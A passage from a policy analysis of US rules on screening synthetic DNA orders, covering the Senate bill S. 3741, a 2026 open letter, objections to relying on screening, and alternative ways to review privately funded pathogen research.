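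A researcher who buys from an uncertified supplier exposes herself and her university to the same penalties as under the July policy. The rule clearly covers Project A. It probably covers Project B's orders too, because the duty applies to recipients of federal money, including the university, although agencies may define the duty more narrowly. The start-up in Project D can buy from anyone, as can a stranger who downloads Project C's model and wants to build what it designs.

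### Will suppliers screen everyone?

According to NTI, the policy should be carried out in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but the policy has no way to enforce this for private buyers. The hope is that suppliers who must screen federally funded customers will find it easier to screen everyone.

Screening rules tied to federal funding will probably extend to some privately funded orders too. Universities rely heavily on federal money, so few large suppliers can afford to lose certification, and many already screen all their customers. A supplier with separate systems for federally funded and other customers would have to establish which customers had federal money, and could lose its certification if it made a mistake.

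Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University argued some years ago in an interview with KBIA, a public radio station, that the price of making genes keeps falling, but a flagged order still takes up a well-paid employee's time. To see how this affects competition, suppose a supplier flags 1% of its orders and spends $150 examining each one, which averages $1.50 across all its orders. If an average order costs $100, a rival that doesn't screen can undercut the supplier by 1.5%. If the price falls to $20, the rival's advantage grows to 7.5%. Requiring federally funded scientists to use only certified suppliers makes screening a way to win customers, as Gronvall hoped.

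But this incentive is weakest where it matters most, among suppliers that sell only to private companies. They have no federally funded customers to lose, and they keep their price advantage. NTI points out that the policy's preamble describes responsible firms having to compete with firms that skip safeguards. The market could also divide, with certified suppliers serving universities and cheaper ones serving everyone else.

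The history of voluntary screening is not encouraging either. Suppliers have had a common procedure since 2009, yet Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, still treat 80% coverage of suppliers and machine makers as a goal for 2030. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and welcomed the new policy, so they have no obvious reason to understate its effect. Covering 80% of companies would provide less than 80% of the protection of full coverage, because a person who means harm can look for a company in the other 20%.

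The policy will probably extend screening to many private customers of large suppliers, but it is much less likely to change the suppliers that most need it. This should become clearer after October 2027 if NIST or the consortium publishes figures on how many private orders go through certified suppliers.

### The Senate bill and the open letter

Congress could require all suppliers to screen DNA orders. On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which would direct the Commerce Department to write binding regulations on DNA synthesis. The screening duty would cover every supplier that sells to American customers, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of the bill.

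PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* reports that the bill would require audits of suppliers and allow civil penalties of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* adds that NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools and rules. The executive branch would also have to review all federal biosecurity powers and plan how to fill the gaps. That review would overlap with work that Executive Order 14292 assigned to OSTP in 2025, but a president could not cancel a review required by statute.

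The bill has wide support outside Congress. On 3 June 2026 scientists, technologists and former officials published a letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping (reproduced in full in GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). Two policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*), the protein designer David Baker and the cryptographer Martin Hellman.

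The letter concedes that the evidence on current biological threats from AI is "genuinely mixed" and bases much of its case on the older danger that people can build viruses from synthetic DNA. It also asks states to consider setting their own requirements, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

Support for this proposal from DNA suppliers is more persuasive than support from AI executives, because the suppliers would bear most of the cost. According to NTI, major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market. They have a commercial reason to do so, since such a law would impose the same costs on rivals that don't screen. A universal rule would also work better than a funding condition because it would cover those rivals.

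The letter asked Congress to act during the 2026 session. S. 3741 went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, and AIP's legislative tracker, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, listed no further action by the end of April. It is unconfirmed whether the committee has voted since. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. NTI wants them to combine it with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the next Congress. NTI also proposes that the Commerce Department write the rules within a year and review them every two years.

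Another House bill, H.R. 3029, would avoid regulation. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents it as a way to strengthen biosecurity through voluntary standards. Better standards would help suppliers that want to screen well but do little about those that don't want to screen.

A law on DNA orders should also be easier to defend in court than a limit on publishing research, because it would regulate the sale of a product and scientists could still publish sequences, papers and models. It would reduce openness mainly for people who are hard to vet, such as independent researchers and members of community laboratories, who may have to wait longer for their orders or do without.

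### Objections to relying on screening

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomes the November policy but warns that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, reports his objection and those of other experts. Under the Senate bill, suppliers would help detect split orders without revealing customers' confidential sequences to each other. The records that the open letter demands would also help investigators, but mostly after something had gone wrong.

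Gronvall objects that the policy applies to newly made benchtop machines, while laboratories already own many older ones. It encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy machines back. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they know, nobody works full time on securing these machines. A universal law on DNA orders would not solve the problem of older machines, because their owners don't need to order finished DNA. Gronvall also notes that scientists can alter an existing organism's DNA without having a new sequence made.

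Foreign suppliers are largely beyond the reach of American law unless they want American customers. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers, and recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their talks on AI. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful that access to the American market will lead foreign companies to screen without a treaty. That could work for a Chinese supplier with many customers at American universities, but it gives a supplier that sells only in China no reason to screen.

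NIST may not have enough money for its new work. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", and Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, doubts that funding will arrive in time for all of them. H.R. 3029 would authorise $5 million a year for related work from 2026 to 2030, according to congress.wiki, but the bill isn't law. Even if it passed, Congress would have to provide the money separately. If NIST certified too few suppliers by October 2027, the government would have to postpone the rule or leave federally funded scientists struggling to buy DNA.

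The costs will also continue once the system is running. Before the Microsoft study appeared in *Science*, screening companies fixed the weaknesses it had exposed, but somebody will have to pay for similar tests and repairs as AI models improve. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may one day become too weak to remain a priority, which is notable coming from a funder of the work.

These objections are reasons not to treat screening as a substitute for laboratory licences or research review, but none is a good reason to leave most private orders outside the rules. Gronvall similarly argues for preparing by spending more on vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

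### Other ways to review private research

DNA-order screening and the Select Agent Program would leave much of Project B unreviewed, especially if its virus isn't on the federal list. Researchers and officials have proposed at least five ways to review such work or hold its sponsors accountable.

| Proposal | Private research it would cover | Penalty for ignoring it | Effect on openness |
|---|---|---|---|
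| Independent biosafety agency | All research that the statute defines as dangerous | Fines, closure or loss of a licence | Small, unless the agency may restrict publication |
| Private funders' conditions | Projects paid for by funders that join | Loss of the grant | Depends on the funder's terms |
| Eligibility for government contracts | Organisations that sell to the government | Loss of sales | Small |
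| Insurance or liability | Any laboratory the law covers | Premiums, or damages after an accident | May discourage sharing |
| Review by journals and preprint servers | Research that its authors submit | Rejection or delay | Direct, because it limits publication |

Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has long argued for an independent agency to oversee the most dangerous pathogen research, whoever funds it. He compares the agency to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear reactors but does not promote nuclear power. An independent agency would avoid the conflict of interest at NIH, which funds much of the research it oversees. The agency would also have the broadest coverage of the five proposals, but Congress would have to create it and define dangerous research more clearly than the July policy does.

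Senator Rand Paul's Risky Research Review Act would create an independent board that could block federal funding for high-risk life-science research. This would make review of Project A more independent of the funding agencies, but a foundation could still pay for Project B without the board's approval.

Foundations could solve part of this problem without waiting for Congress. NTI's Bio Funders Compact asks research funders to include biosafety and biosecurity checks in their funding decisions. If Project B's foundation did this, the team would face a review much like the one for a federal grant, although the foundation would need its own experts. The foundation could also require the team to publish all results that were safe to share. But joining the compact is voluntary, so a start-up's investors might refuse, and a scientist whom one foundation rejected could apply to another.

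The government could instead use its purchasing power. Hopkins recommends federal procurement requirements as one way to spread DNA screening. A definite rule would give a vaccine company a stronger reason to comply than the July policy's vague warning about future contracts. Such a rule could also influence a frontier developer that sells AI services to federal agencies. But it would not affect Project C's institute, which gives its model away, or a start-up with no government customers.

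In 2017, Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then researchers at Oxford, proposed that laboratories pay for the expected harm to the public from dangerous research, possibly through compulsory liability insurance. To use invented numbers, an experiment with a one in 100,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage would have an expected harm of $10 million a year. A team that had to pay that much for insurance might choose a safer virus.

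However, nobody knows the true probability, and a tenfold error in estimating it would change the premium tenfold. Insurers might also refuse to cover a possible pandemic at any price. Without insurance, the threat of a lawsuit does little, because no laboratory could pay for a disaster of that size and the victims might never prove where it started. Liability could also make scientists reluctant to share data that a court might later use against them. Liability seems better suited to smaller, more traceable accidents, such as an infection among laboratory staff.

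The last proposal relies on publishers. In its July policy, the US Government asks them to consider special review procedures for potential DGOF research, and suggests that editors examine such manuscripts more strictly than in ordinary peer review. This review would apply whoever funded the work, but it would come after the experiment and miss unpublished research like that in Projects D and E.

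Preprint servers could act earlier than journals, and some already check submissions for obvious dangers, but their checks are usually brief. James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink, who study biosecurity, warned in a 2022 article that the growth of preprints makes it harder to manage risks at publication. They suggested assessing the risks at preregistration, when scientists record their plans before starting a study. That would help most with careful scientists who already want advice. A team that disliked the assessment could still do the experiment and post the results on its own website if every journal and server rejected them.
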